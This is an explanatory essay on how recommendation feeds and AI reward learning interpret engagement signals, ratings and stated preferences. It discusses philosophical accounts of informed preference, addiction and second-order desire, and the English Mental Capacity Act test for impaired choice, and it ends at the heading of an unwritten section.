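# When to treat a user's stated choices as impaired in learning from engagement

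## Clicks, ratings and statements as evidence of what a user wants

Many AI systems adapt to their users. A video feed picks the next clip partly based on what the person has watched, and chatbot companies train later versions partly on users' ratings. In each case, someone has to decide what the behaviour is evidence of. A person who watches a clip to the end may have wanted to see it or may have found it hard to stop, and the viewing record looks the same either way. Economists and philosophers argued about this gap between choosing and wanting long before recommendation software existed. It now also concerns researchers in AI alignment, who work on getting AI systems to act on what people want or value.

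Ruth, an invented user, opens the settings of a video app on Tuesday afternoon and asks for less gambling content. That night she watches gambling clips for ninety minutes, mostly of people playing online slot machines, and gives one a thumbs-up. On Wednesday morning she regrets it. The app's designers need a rule for what to show her on Wednesday night.

Ruth's ninety minutes are an *engagement signal*, meaning recorded behaviour that a company uses as evidence of what a user wants. Other examples are clicks, session length and return visits. These signals are plentiful, but users intend few of them as messages. Her thumbs-up is an *in-the-moment rating*, a judgement of a single output that the user gives during use. Ruth meant it as a message, but only about one clip, and she gave it in the middle of the session. Her request in the settings is a *stated preference*, which is anything a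 person says she wants in an instruction, a setting or a survey. The request applies to a whole category of content, and she made it when she wasn't watching any of it.

She could have gone further and made an *advance commitment*, a choice that limits her own later choices, such as a lock that closes the app at eleven. Unlike a setting, a lock shows that the user expects to want something later that she would now rather not have, and that she is willing to give up options to avoid it.

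*Later endorsement* is a person's judgement, after the event, of whether she is glad of what she did or received. Ruth's regret on Wednesday is a negative judgement of this kind. It comes too late to change Tuesday's feed, but designers can use it to check which of the earlier signals best predicted it. The check is fallible because Ruth may regret the lost sleep more than the gambling, in which case ninety minutes of cookery would have left her just as sorry.

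### From behaviour to an objective

*Reward learning* means estimating, from human behaviour or feedback, the objective that developers then train an AI system to pursue. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes the most common version for language models. Developers collect people's judgements of different outputs, fit a reward function (a rule that gives each output a number) to predict those judgements, and then train the system to score highly on it. This is useful because people can often recognise what they can't describe. Someone who can't describe a song she would love can still say which of two songs she prefers, and from enough such comparisons a model can identify the features that shape her preferences.

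A related method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers from people's behaviour a reward function that would explain it. In its original form it assumes that the behaviour is optimal, so it would count Ruth's ninety minutes as well spent by her own standards. Any such method needs a *choice model*, an assumption that links what a person wants to what she does, including the errors she makes. Much of the technical work on impaired choice consists of improving these models. Errors in the choice model carry over into the inferred reward function, and Gabriel (2020) points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that an objective can be almost right and still lead to disaster once a system optimises hard for it.

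Clatterbuck and her co-authors say that any method of learning preferences should give consistent results and measure what it is supposed to measure. Ruth's viewing might meet the first requirement but not the second. She could watch slot-machine clips every night for a month, and the record would be consistent but still an inaccurate measure of what she wants.

### How a feed combines the signals

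A feed is cruder than full reward learning. Its models learn to predict behaviour, and the company decides how much each behaviour counts. In *How Platform Recommenders Work*, Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) reconstructed the process from company posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. Automated filters first remove prohibited items. A fast, rough model then cuts what may be millions of candidates to about 500. A slower model scores each remaining item, and a final step reorders the top of the list, for instance to keep one subject from filling the screen.

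The score is mostly a weighted sum of predictions about what this user will do with this item. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, a philosophical article on recommendation and authenticity, reproduces the simplified formula of Thorburn and his co-authors:

Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected viewing time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

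Pr stands for probability. The weights are illustrative, and the formula doesn't specify a unit for viewing time, so this example uses minutes. Suppose that late on Tuesday the app has two candidates for Ruth's next video. For a slot-machine clip, its models predict a 10% chance of a like, 2% of a comment and 1% of a share, with three minutes of viewing and a 30% chance that the clip is clickbait. For a bicycle-repair video, they predict a 30% chance of a like, 5% of a comment and 4% of a share, with a minute and a half of viewing and a 5% chance that the video is clickbait. Neither comes from a fake account or contains news.

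- Slot-machine clip: 0.10 + 0.06 + 0.10 + 12.00 − 3.00 = 9.26
- Bicycle-repair video: 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.40 + 6.00 − 0.50 = 6.35

The slot-machine clip scores higher because of its viewing time, although Ruth is three times as likely to like the repair video and four times as likely to share it. If an engineer halves the weight on viewing time, from 4 to 2, the repair video scores higher, at 3.35 to the clip's 3.26, even though nothing about Ruth has changed.

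The sum doesn't include Ruth's request for less gambling content. A designer could add a similar signal, since platforms do give negative weights to actions such as pressing "See Fewer Posts Like This" on Instagram. Suppose the models predict a 20% chance that Ruth presses such a button for the slot-machine clip and a 1% chance for the repair video. To reverse the original order, the new term would need a negative weight of more than 15, which is 1.5 times the largest weight in the formula. Even then, a predicted button press is a poor substitute for the request she has already made. Because she made that request in the settings, she may see no reason to press the button, so the predicted probability could be low for the very content she firmly wants less of.

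Real weights differ a good deal from the illustrative ones. X, formerly Twitter, has published the code that ranks its default feed, including the signal weights, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog analysis that its author prepared with the help of AI, counts about sixty predicted actions in that code, among them muting, blocking and marking a post "not interested". It lists the weight of a like as 0.5 and of each second of viewing as 0.004, so 125 seconds of predicted viewing add as much to a post's score as a like predicted with certainty. In the simplified formula, 15 seconds are enough if viewing time is measured in minutes. The Ruth calculation therefore overstates how much viewing time counts in a feed like X's. It may be closer for video, since Thorburn and his co-authors report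 that YouTube prioritises watch time and TikTok prioritises retention and time spent in the app.

Companies also set weights for reasons other than an action's worth. According to the same blog analysis, X's engineers give rare actions large weights partly because the predicted probabilities of those actions are tiny and would otherwise add almost nothing to the sum. Thorburn and colleagues add that companies adjust weights when the interface changes. For example, a bigger like button attracts more likes, so each one means less. Some companies let an algorithm choose the weights to maximise a single overriding measure, such as whether users come back.

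Still, commercial incentives influence the choice of that measure. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) argues that some platforms put clicks and likes ahead of stronger signals of long-term value to the user because short-term engagement suits an advertising business and product teams are rewarded for short-term gains in usage. When Twitter released an earlier version of its code in 2023, Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* welcomed the high weight on predicted negative feedback because it let people improve their feeds by marking what they disliked, but said that explicit, intuitive controls would be far better.

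### What an AI system could be aligned with

Better weights would not remove the underlying ambiguity. Brown imagines scrolling past one video and stopping for twelve seconds on the next, and lists six explanations that would all fit that record. He may have enjoyed the video and want more like it. It may have caught his eye, though he has no preference between the two. It may have caught his eye, though he thinks such videos are a waste of time and would rather have more of the kind he skipped, or thinks both kinds are a waste and wants a third. He may not have been watching, because his spouse was talking to him. Or he may have watched in irritation and never want to see another like it. This kind of confusion also occurs in practice. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a Stanford-led study which found that X's feed wrongly treats outrage as interest.

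Ruth watched for ninety minutes and gave a thumbs-up, so nobody was distracting her and she probably liked at least one clip. But this doesn't show whether she wants to be a person who spends her nights this way. Brown, following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, calls that a second-order desire, a desire about which of one's desires to act on, and argues that behavioural signals track such desires poorly. He borrows the economist Amartya Sen's point that someone watching a smoker light a cigarette cannot see whether the smoker is enjoying a reward or feeling ashamed of having bought another pack.

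So designers have to decide what they are trying to serve before deciding which evidence to trust. Gabriel distinguishes six candidates. The right-hand column applies each to Ruth.

| Target | What the AI system does | Ruth's feed on Wednesday night |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she tells it to do | Fewer videos with the label "gambling", though the same clips may slip through under "gaming" |
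| Expressed intentions | What she means it to do | Fewer slot-machine clips under any label |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows she prefers | More slot-machine clips |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if rational and informed | Whatever she would ask for with a clear view of how such nights go |
| Interests | What is best for her, objectively speaking | Possibly nothing after midnight |
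| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines this | Perhaps limits on promoting gambling to anyone, whatever Ruth prefers |

Engagement-based ranking is closest to learning from revealed preferences, an approach that Gabriel grants has some advantages. The data are available, a system can respond in real time, and welfare economists have studied the approach closely. Some of his doubts are practical. Many different reward functions fit any stretch of behaviour, and choosing among them requires contested assumptions about how rational people are. Behaviour also provides evidence only about situations people encounter, so it reveals little about emergencies and other rare cases that may matter a great deal morally.

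He then asks why revealed preferences should carry any authority. People want things that harm them, because they do not know the consequences, are addicted, discount the future steeply, or wish to hurt themselves. They have preferences about how others should live, some of them malicious. People also adapt to deprivation, so someone with few opportunities may come to want little and believe she deserves little. Of these points, the one about self-harm applies to Ruth, but only if something like addiction is at work, which a bad night's sleep does not establish.

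The targets further down the table have their own problems. To aim at informed preferences, designers must put a filter between the behaviour they observe and the preferences they act on, and that filter depends on somebody's assumptions. Gabriel also doubts that it would remove self-destructive wishes, because on David Hume's view of reason a fully informed and instrumentally rational person can have any aim, including one that harms her. Interests avoid this difficulty, but nobody can observe them directly. One proposal combines informed preferences and interests by defining *interests* as what a person would choose for herself if informed, reflective and unimpaired, her *idealised choice*. Gabriel himself favours principles that combine several of the targets, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) also considers the competing claims of users,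 developers and society.

### Two questions and two errors

*Discounting* a signal means giving it less weight as evidence of a person's interests. *Overriding* a person means acting against what she has said she wants. Designers can discount a signal without overriding the person, as when the app gives less weight to Ruth's late-night viewing and follows her setting.

This raises the question of when a system should give more weight to what a person says than to what they do. Clatterbuck and her co-authors think a policy of "do as I say, not as I do" may be best where users expect the AI system to do better than they would themselves. Ruth's case seems to fit, since her request reads naturally as one for help against her own habits. Brown holds that a recommender designed to respect second-order desires would almost have to ask people directly what they want it to recommend.

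But statements can mislead too, so a system also has to decide when to discount them. Clatterbuck and colleagues review the familiar faults of self-report. People misremember, they shade their answers to look good to others or to themselves, and what they say about hypothetical choices can be a poor guide to real ones. These faults don't affect all self-reports equally. Clatterbuck and colleagues also cite a survey of about 22,000 Germans in which asking people how willing they were to take risks gave a fairly reliable estimate of their general attitude to risk and predicted their behaviour in experiments with real money. Gabriel raises a more serious worry, that a person can express an intention clearly and still be irrational or misinformed in forming it. Suppose that at one in the morning Ruth goes back to the settings and asks for more gambling content. This request is as explicit as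 the one she made on Tuesday afternoon. If a compulsion to gamble produced it, the fact that she stated it explicitly doesn't make it more trustworthy than her viewing.

*Impairment*, a condition that stops a choice from expressing the person's own informed judgement, would justify discounting either signal. Designers who look for it can make two mistakes. They can trust an impaired choice, in which case the app feeds a compulsion and records the result as satisfaction. They can also dismiss a competent choice, as when a company decides that an adult who says she likes watching poker does not mean it, even though she knows the downsides and would say the same on any morning.

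Because Ruth made two conflicting choices, an app can trust an impaired choice and dismiss a competent one at the same time, so the two errors don't simply trade off between protection and deference. If she was thinking clearly when she chose the setting on Tuesday afternoon but was impaired when she watched the clips that night, an app that follows her viewing makes both errors. An app that follows the setting makes both if an unfounded, panicky fear of addiction drove her request and she simply enjoyed the clips. Telling these cases apart takes evidence about the conditions in which she made each choice, and neither the ninety minutes of viewing nor the setting provides it.

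## Interests as what a person would choose under ideal conditions

People often want things that turn out badly for them because they know too little. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, imagines a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know they are incompatible. People can also lack a desire for things they would enjoy. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it, even though she would love it. If a person's good consisted in getting what she actually wants, the marriage would be good for the woman, and pineapple would not be good for the person who has never tried it.

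A philosopher could respond by setting desires aside and listing things that are good for everyone. Many are reluctant to do this because they think a person's good should depend on something in her. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, grants the appeal of this idea, which avoids a problem of alienation. If a person's good need not be connected to anything that moves her, it is unclear why she should take an interest in it.

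*Full-information accounts* still base a person's good on her desires, but only on those she would have if she were well informed. Roughly, a thing is good for her if she would want it for herself once she knew enough about it. Sobel traces the inspiration to John Stuart Mill, who thought that to compare two ways of living we should ask people who are fully acquainted with both. Versions of the account differ in what must be corrected about a person before her desires count, and these differences matter a great deal for someone with an addiction.

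### Four definitions

The American philosopher Richard Brandt proposes that "good" should mean "rational to desire", and that a desire is rational if the person would have it after what he calls cognitive psychotherapy. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) describes this process. The person draws on the accepted science of her day, factual claims justified by publicly accessible evidence, and logic. She then repeatedly and vividly pictures every piece of this information that would have a specific effect on her desires. Brandt calls this reflection value-free because nobody tells her what she ought to want.

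Ruth could try this with her gambling clips by picturing the odds on a slot machine, the last few nights she spent watching, and how she felt at work the next day. By Brandt's test, her desire to watch is irrational if it fades and rational if it survives, however much her friends disapprove. Brandt idealises what she knows and how vividly she pictures it, but he doesn't require her to be free of cravings.

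The economist John Harsanyi separated *manifest* preferences, which show in a person's behaviour, from *true* ones. Manifest preferences include any that rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. Harsanyi's 1982 definition, quoted by crazy88 (a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong) and a co-author, describes true preferences as those the person would have if he knew all the relevant facts, never reasoned carelessly and was in the "state of mind most conducive to rational choice". This last condition has no counterpart in Brandt's procedure. It could rule out choices people make when drunk, panicking or craving something, but the definition doesn't specify which states of mind qualify.

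Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, along with full information about his body, mind, circumstances and history, and about the laws that govern them. A's *instrumental rationality*, his ability to choose effective means to his ends, also has no defects. Railton calls this idealized person A+. He then asks what A+ would want A to want, or to seek, if A+ were in A's actual condition and circumstances. The answer identifies A's objective interests, and something is good for A if it would satisfy one of them.

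Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country who feels ill and craves a glass of milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse. Clear fluids would help, though he'd find them distasteful. Lonnie-Plus, an idealized Lonnie who knows all this, would want Lonnie to want clear fluids. Railton adds that the fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and situation, not because of Lonnie-Plus's wish. Those facts also explain why Lonnie-Plus would have that wish.

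Political theorists studying power arrived at similar definitions, which don't require the person to have superhuman knowledge. William Connolly, in *The Terms of Political Discourse* (1974), proposed that one policy is more in a person's real interest than another if he would choose its results for himself after experiencing the results of both. Steven Lukes, in *Power: A Radical View* (1974), held that people's real interests are what they would choose under conditions of relative autonomy, and in particular independently of whoever has power over them.

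To explain how power can work without visible conflict, Lukes discusses Matthew Crenson's study of two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago acted against air pollution in 1949, but Gary, where a single steel company dominated, waited until 1962. Lukes argues that the delay in Gary didn't show that its residents were content to breathe dirty air. There is a similar doubt about Ruth's feed, because the company that records her choices also arranges the options and may influence what she comes to like. By Lukes's standard, nothing she does inside the app is a fully independent expression of her interests.

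### Why the informed self has to give advice

A person's good can't be defined as what she would want for herself if she were fully informed, because she would then no longer need some of the things she needs now. The LessWrong post gives the example of someone who wants to see a film. She has good reason to look up the session times, but her fully informed counterpart already knows them and has no desire to look them up.

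The error becomes dangerous in cases of addiction. Daniel, another invented user, is addicted to online slot machines, and a clinic has offered him treatment that he doesn't want. Suppose that full information and flawless reasoning would rid him of the craving. The informed Daniel would then not need treatment, and he might prefer to keep his gambling account open because he could play for ten minutes and stop. If the actual Daniel's good were whatever the informed Daniel wants for himself, it would be good for the actual Daniel to go without treatment and keep his account open.

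Railton's question gives a different result. The informed Daniel considers what he would want if he were in the actual Daniel's position, craving included. He would probably want the treatment, a block on the account, and perhaps someone else to look after his bank card. These measures are good for Daniel because he isn't ideal. *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*, a philosophical article on idealised agents, quotes Sobel's warning that otherwise the reasons a person has "because he is a nonidealized agent get lost or altered". For example, an advance commitment such as a lock that closes the app at eleven would be pointless for an informed Ruth who never had trouble stopping, but she might recommend it to the actual Ruth.

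In the example, information removed Daniel's craving, but Railton's conditions don't guarantee that it would. A smoker can know everything about nicotine and still want a cigarette. If the informed Daniel still cared about playing more than about anything else, his perfectly rational advice might be to find more money for it. Gabriel's doubt that information and instrumental reason would remove self-destructive wishes applies here too.

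Railton expects such cases to be unusual. Physical and psychological well-being are among the things people care about most, even on reflection, so what A+ would want for A should usually match what keeps A well. But this is a prediction about human psychology, not part of the definition. Railton accepts that some people might have objective interests in things that others find repulsive, and he warns against wishful thinking about this. Anyone who wants to guarantee that Daniel's craving won't count has to add the condition that the person choosing is unimpaired.

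### Willing and unwilling addicts

Harry Frankfurt offers another way to deal with the craving, starting from what the actual person thinks of it. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he contrasts *first-order desires*, which are desires to do or have something, with second-order desires, the idea Brown borrows from him. Someone who wants to watch a slot-machine clip has a first-order desire, and they also have a second-order desire if they want not to want it.

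Frankfurt says a person has a *second-order volition* when she wants a particular desire to move her to act. In his example, a doctor who treats drug addicts might want to feel the craving for a drug, to understand his patients better, without wanting the craving to lead him to take it. The doctor has a second-order desire to feel the craving but no second-order volition to act on it.

The unwilling addict has two conflicting first-order desires, to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to win. When he takes the drug anyway, he acts on a desire he has tried to disown. The willing addict has the same physical craving but is glad of it, and would try to restore it if it began to fade. Frankfurt also describes a *wanton*, an addict who has no view about which of his desires should move him.

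All three take the drug, so their behaviour may look the same. An engagement-based feed that ranks items only by predicted behaviour effectively models every user as a wanton.

Frankfurt's distinction supports giving more weight to what the unwilling addict says he wants than to his behaviour. The willing addict is a harder case. His endorsement of his addiction is his own, and it may be stable and sincere. A designer who dismisses it has to explain why this man's judgement of his life counts for less than that of a mountaineer who also accepts serious risks. But the addiction may have produced the endorsement. Someone who can't stop has a motive to decide that he never wanted to, because this is less painful than failing.

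Frankfurt thinks the willing addict takes the drug freely and is responsible for doing so, but that his will is not free, because his craving would make him take the drug even if he changed his mind. Since he would take it either way, his taking it is no evidence that he endorses doing so. Only his stated approval is evidence of that, and it needs checking. Suppose Daniel says he is happy to gamble every night, but believes he has lost £400 this year when he has lost £9,000. He might not approve if he knew the correct figure. If he learns it and still approves, and says so again after some weeks away from the app, the case for counting his approval is much stronger. Railton's account would then have to count it too, unless some other fact about Daniel would lead his informed self to advise against gambling.

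Railton and Frankfurt both appeal to second-order desires, or desires about desires. Murphy (1999) points out that among the full-information accounts of Sidgwick, Brandt and Railton, only Railton's uses them. Railton relies on the desires of a person's informed counterpart, whereas Frankfurt relies on those of the actual addict, which may rest on mistakes. Ruth's wish to be rid of her interest in gambling clips, for example, could come from an unfounded fear that she is becoming addicted. Frankfurt's distinction would identify the wish as hers but wouldn't show whether it was well informed.

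### Feeds and second-order desires

Brown uses Frankfurt's idea as one part of an account of authenticity, and calls this part *volitional alignment*. On his account, a person is more authentic when she reflectively endorses the desires she acts on. His examples include an addict who tries and fails to stop, and a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and would rather be a painter. The lawyer wants to practise law enough to turn up every day, but she doesn't endorse that desire.

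He argues against current feeds by combining this with the point from his scrolling example that behaviour is a poor guide to second-order desires. Since platforms rank mainly by users' behavioural history, he concludes that feeds foster misalignment "by design". He adds that some of this behaviour is barely a choice. When a flashy video catches his eye for a few seconds, he doesn't decide to watch it, yet a platform may give those seconds more weight than a rating he gave on purpose.

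Part of this conclusion goes further than the argument supports. If behaviour is poor evidence of second-order desires, a feed built on it will often fail to serve them, but it won't necessarily push people away from them. Errors could go in either direction, and a feed might introduce someone to a hobby he had hoped to take up. A feed would systematically frustrate second-order desires only if the material that holds people's attention also tended to be material they would rather not want. Brown cites evidence for this, including an experiment on phone use in which most participants set themselves binding limits and kept them. But that evidence concerns how long people spend on their phones and is less informative about which videos a feed should choose.

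Brown also writes that all addictions threaten authentic agency because they impair people's ability to act on their second-order desires. This is true of Frankfurt's unwilling addict, but the willing addict does act on his second-order desires, so he is authentic if volitional alignment is the only measure. Brown would need the other part of his account, self-understanding, to explain what is wrong in the willing addict's case.

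Asking people what they want is also an imperfect remedy, because they may not fully understand themselves. Brown accepts that people form some preferences only when someone asks about them. The lawyer might first realise that she wants to paint when a colleague asks whether she always pictured herself in law. A feed can prompt similar discoveries. Brown reports that Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and Spotify offered her a playlist it called "sapphic". If both services had shown her only what she asked for, she probably would not have seen these recommendations.

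Feeds can also mislead people about themselves. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim woman whose feed fills with conservative religious content. She concludes that she must behave like a conservative and cuts down on contact with her relatives, but the platform may have chosen the content because of her neighbourhood. Brown therefore wants feeds that users can control and that explain their recommendations. Farah could then learn whether "users like you" means people who behave like her or people who live nearby. He acknowledges that many users ignore the controls they have, but notes that this finding covers existing tools such as "see fewer posts like this", not a feed that people could instruct in conversation.

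A person may have no considered view on a matter until something prompts her to form one. Ruth's setting records a view she had already reached. On many other matters she has not yet formed any second-order desires, and the framing of a system's question about them could influence her answer.

### Whether one advisor could judge every life

Full-information accounts face a further difficulty even when nobody is addicted, because they assume there is a definite answer to what the informed person would want.

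Brandt asks people to picture the facts vividly, but the same fact can be pictured vividly in different ways. Ruth could learn what a year of gambling does to a household from a table of debts, a film about one family, or an hour with someone who lost a house. All three could be accurate and still leave her with different desires. Philosophers associate this objection with Velleman. The order in which someone learns the facts may also matter, as Railton partly concedes. He suggests that we could work out what A+ would want by adding beliefs to A a few at a time, since we can often predict how a small change in belief would alter a desire. But he says this works only if the order makes no difference in the end, which he calls "a big 'if'".

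Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concludes that the approach is unworkable. According to the LessWrong post's reconstruction of his argument, some lives can be judged only by someone who has lived them, and living one life can make a person unable to experience another without bias. For example, a woman who has spent forty years in a convent can't then find out what it is like to spend her twenties in nightclubs without that past.

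Sobel considers an advisor who lives each life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. He thinks this fails too. Remembering a life from a very different point of view may be nothing like living it, and suddenly recovering so many memories might drive the advisor mad. An advisor who stayed sane might see an ordinary human life as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that the actual person would be better off dead. People's outlooks also change over time, so each person would have many informed selves, who might give conflicting advice.

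Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, argues that the idea of a fully informed advisor is incoherent. Norlin (1995), in a review of her article, explains the argument by contrasting a choice between lives with a choice between ice creams. Trying liquorice ice cream doesn't change a person's ability to appreciate peach, but it takes one kind of person to appreciate a life of sympathetic attention to others and another kind to appreciate a life of resolute obtuseness. To appreciate both fully, an advisor would have to change character so completely between them that no stable personality would be left to prefer one.

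Rosati also doubts that the advisor's wishes would have any authority over the actual person. To understand how a tactless woman's remarks hurt her friends, the advisor must feel some of what the friends feel. The woman may lack that empathy, and if so, the advisor's opinion may not matter to her. In Norlin's comparison, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself wants her to.

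Several replies make the advisor more capable. In *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong discussion of Sobel's paper, gwern dismisses the fears of madness and contempt as anthropomorphism, because a sufficiently powerful judge needn't have human weaknesses. This may answer Sobel, but it makes Rosati's worry about authority worse, because the more an advisor's mind differs from Ruth's, the less obvious it is that its preferences show what is good for her.

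Norlin instead proposes requiring less information. He observes that Rosati's arguments apply only to accounts that require a person to know everything about her options. An account that required her to know only what she is capable of knowing would avoid them, and Rosati might even accept it. Murphy likewise suggests that a more modest information condition could avoid both Sobel's and Rosati's criticisms. Someone would then have to decide how much information is enough. Loeb objects to tying the standard to the science of the person's own day, as Brandt does, because a person's good would then depend on when she lived. If researchers discovered next year that watching gambling clips leads people to gamble, the discovery would change what anyone could know about what was good for Ruth this year, but not what was good for her.

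The authority problem also looks less serious when the advisor stays close to the actual person. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies to Rosati that a person's ideals are among her motivations, so an account can include what she hopes to become as well as what moves her now. Railton expects that a person who became vividly convinced that she wouldn't want something on full reflection would feel this as a reason not to act on her desire for it, even if the desire remained. Ruth's regret on Wednesday morning suggests that she would care about advice from her informed self.

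Another reply is that an AI system needs an estimate of a person's good, not a definition that settles every case. The LessWrong post makes this argument about *coherent extrapolated volition*, a 2004 proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that a powerful AI system should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. The post suggests simulating many versions of a person, developed from different starting points, and letting them vote and bargain like members of a parliament. This would combine their conflicting views without requiring a single advisor who has lived every life. The post acknowledges that members may misjudge lives they haven't experienced, and that a randomly chosen parliament might produce "a vote by the mad" if most possible lives would drive a person insane.

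Gaps in the answers may also be tolerable, since Railton allows that several options could be equally good for a person. Philosophers still disagree about whether the approach succeeds. In *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) finds informed-preference theories more plausible than their critics maintain. In *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, Zhuang (2025) argues that Railton's version will have difficulty achieving all its aims.

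For most decisions about a feed, the modest version is enough. Ruth only has to compare a night of slot-machine clips with a night of something else, and she has probably had plenty of both. Sobel's and Rosati's objections matter more for choices that would change who a person is, such as whether to have children or join a religious order. An AI system has little basis for claiming to know what the informed person would prefer in those cases.

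### The circularity problem

Whichever version designers adopt, they need a reason for each condition they impose. David Enoch, in *Why Idealize?* (2005), argues that people who think desires create value can't supply one. He uses the example of a watch, which Sobel's 2009 article discusses at length. Checking the watch's battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, no reading could be wrong and there would be nothing to check. Similarly, Enoch argues, if desires make things good, there is no reason to correct the desires first. He suspects that theorists already have views about what is good for people and choose conditions that lead to those views.

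Sobel replies that information has its own purpose, which is to ensure that the person's desire responds to what the option would really be like. He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The organisers might have her cleanse her palate between flavours and make sure she is equally hungry for each, and they can do this without any idea which flavour should win. He adds that anyone who wanted to rig the result would be unlikely to choose a fully informed agent, because it is hard to know what such an agent would want.

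This is a good defence of information, but it doesn't extend to impairment. Daniel has played slot machines thousands of times and may know exactly what the next session will be like. Taking away his craving wouldn't give him a more accurate picture of the game. It would change what he wants. The requirement that a choice be unimpaired therefore needs its own justification, and without one it is open to Enoch's charge. The reasoning could go like this:

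1. Gambling is against Daniel's interests because he wouldn't choose it under ideal conditions.
2. Conditions aren't ideal while he is impaired.
3. He must be impaired, because he keeps choosing to gamble, which is against his interests.

The third step relies on the conclusion that the first was supposed to establish. The same three steps would also appear to prove that anyone who chooses fasting, mountaineering or six hours of chess a night is impaired. A company could use them to decide that Ruth asked for less gambling content in a moment of panic, on the grounds that no clear-headed user would turn down videos she obviously enjoys.

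It is still circular to define impairment as a condition that stops a choice from expressing the person's own informed judgement if "informed judgement" only means what she would choose under ideal conditions. A commenter on the LessWrong post describes the same defect in chess programming. Telling a program to make moves that are wise and won't later turn out to be bad gives it nothing to compute, so the programmer has to specify what counts as winning.

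So designers need a test of impairment that they can apply without first deciding whether the choice is a good one. In Lonnie's case, a doctor can establish that he is dehydrated without taking any view on milk. For Daniel, the equivalent evidence would concern how he chooses: whether he can take in and weigh what he knows about his losses, which is close to what legal tests of capacity examine, or whether he can stop when he tries to. Assessors must be able to use the test to find that a choice they dislike is unimpaired, or that one they welcome is impaired, such as a panicky decision to delete every app on the phone.

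Some people whom designers would like to protect may also pass an independent test. A willing addict could pass if he understands his losses, weighs them and still prefers to gamble. Designers would then have to accept that gambling is in his interests, or judge what is good for him by some standard other than what he would choose under ideal conditions.

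## When a choice counts as impaired: decision-making capacity and addiction

Doctors and judges in England and Wales already have an independent test of this kind in the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. It assesses *decision-making capacity*, the ability to understand, retain and weigh the information relevant to a particular decision, and to communicate a choice. Parliament wrote the Act with decisions about surgery, care homes and bank accounts in mind, but designers can ask the same questions about choices in a video feed.

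### How the legal test works

An assessor must begin by assuming that the person has capacity. Anyone who doubts it has to show that incapacity is more likely than not. If Daniel refuses treatment for his gambling, the clinic would have to show that he lacks the capacity to refuse.

Before reaching that conclusion, the clinic must take all practicable steps to help him decide. Under section 3 of the Act, he counts as able to understand something if he can follow an explanation suited to his circumstances, for example in simple language or with pictures. Suppose again that Daniel badly underestimates his losses. A clinician who goes through his bank statements with him may find that he immediately understands how much he has lost. If so, he was able to decide all along and only lacked information.

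The clinic also cannot treat him as unable to decide merely because his decision is unwise. A strange decision may give a doctor reason to look more closely, but she then needs evidence about how he makes it.

That evidence concerns four abilities. Daniel must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it in making the decision, and communicate his decision by speech, sign language or any other means. If he lacks any one of these abilities, he is unable to make the decision. The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way and of not deciding at all. He doesn't have to remember it for long, so he may still have made a competent decision at night even if he has forgotten the explanation by morning.

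Weighing is the ability most likely to be in doubt in addiction, and the hardest to assess. In *Re E*, a 2012 case about a woman with severe anorexia, the Court of Protection accepted that she could understand and retain the relevant information and communicate her decision. But the judge found that she lacked capacity because her fear of gaining weight left her unable to weigh the advantages and disadvantages of eating in any meaningful way. A person can therefore know all the facts and still fail the test if those facts can't influence her decision.

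The inability must also result from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain (Section 2). This can be temporary, and Coventry City Council's guide, *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, includes the effects of drugs and alcohol. If Daniel decided badly only because a friend was bullying him, he would need another kind of protection. So would a user if a feed's design wore down her resistance. The pressure may be wrong, but it doesn't by itself cause a disturbance of the mind.

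Under section 2, nobody can establish incapacity merely by pointing to a person's age, appearance or condition, or to behaviour that might lead others to make unjustified assumptions, so a diagnosis of addiction would not be enough on its own. In *London Borough of Tower Hamlets v PB* (2020), the judge held that the council had not rebutted the presumption that a man with a long history of alcohol misuse and alcohol-related brain damage could decide where to live and what care to accept.

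A finding of incapacity covers one decision at one time. Daniel might be unable to decide about another deposit at two in the morning, halfway through a session, but able to decide about treatment at noon. A company that stored the label "impaired" in his profile would be recording something the legal test can't establish.

Capacity is a much lower standard than idealised choice. It requires the ability to understand, not full information, so a person can competently choose something against her interests because she doesn't know enough. The test also concerns how people make decisions, so it is awkward to apply when they fail to carry them out. Daniel might competently decide at noon to stop gambling, but then open his account again that night. He may have competently changed his mind, or he may have lost the ability to act on a judgement he still holds. Which description fits depends partly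 on how addiction affects choice.

### What addiction does to choice

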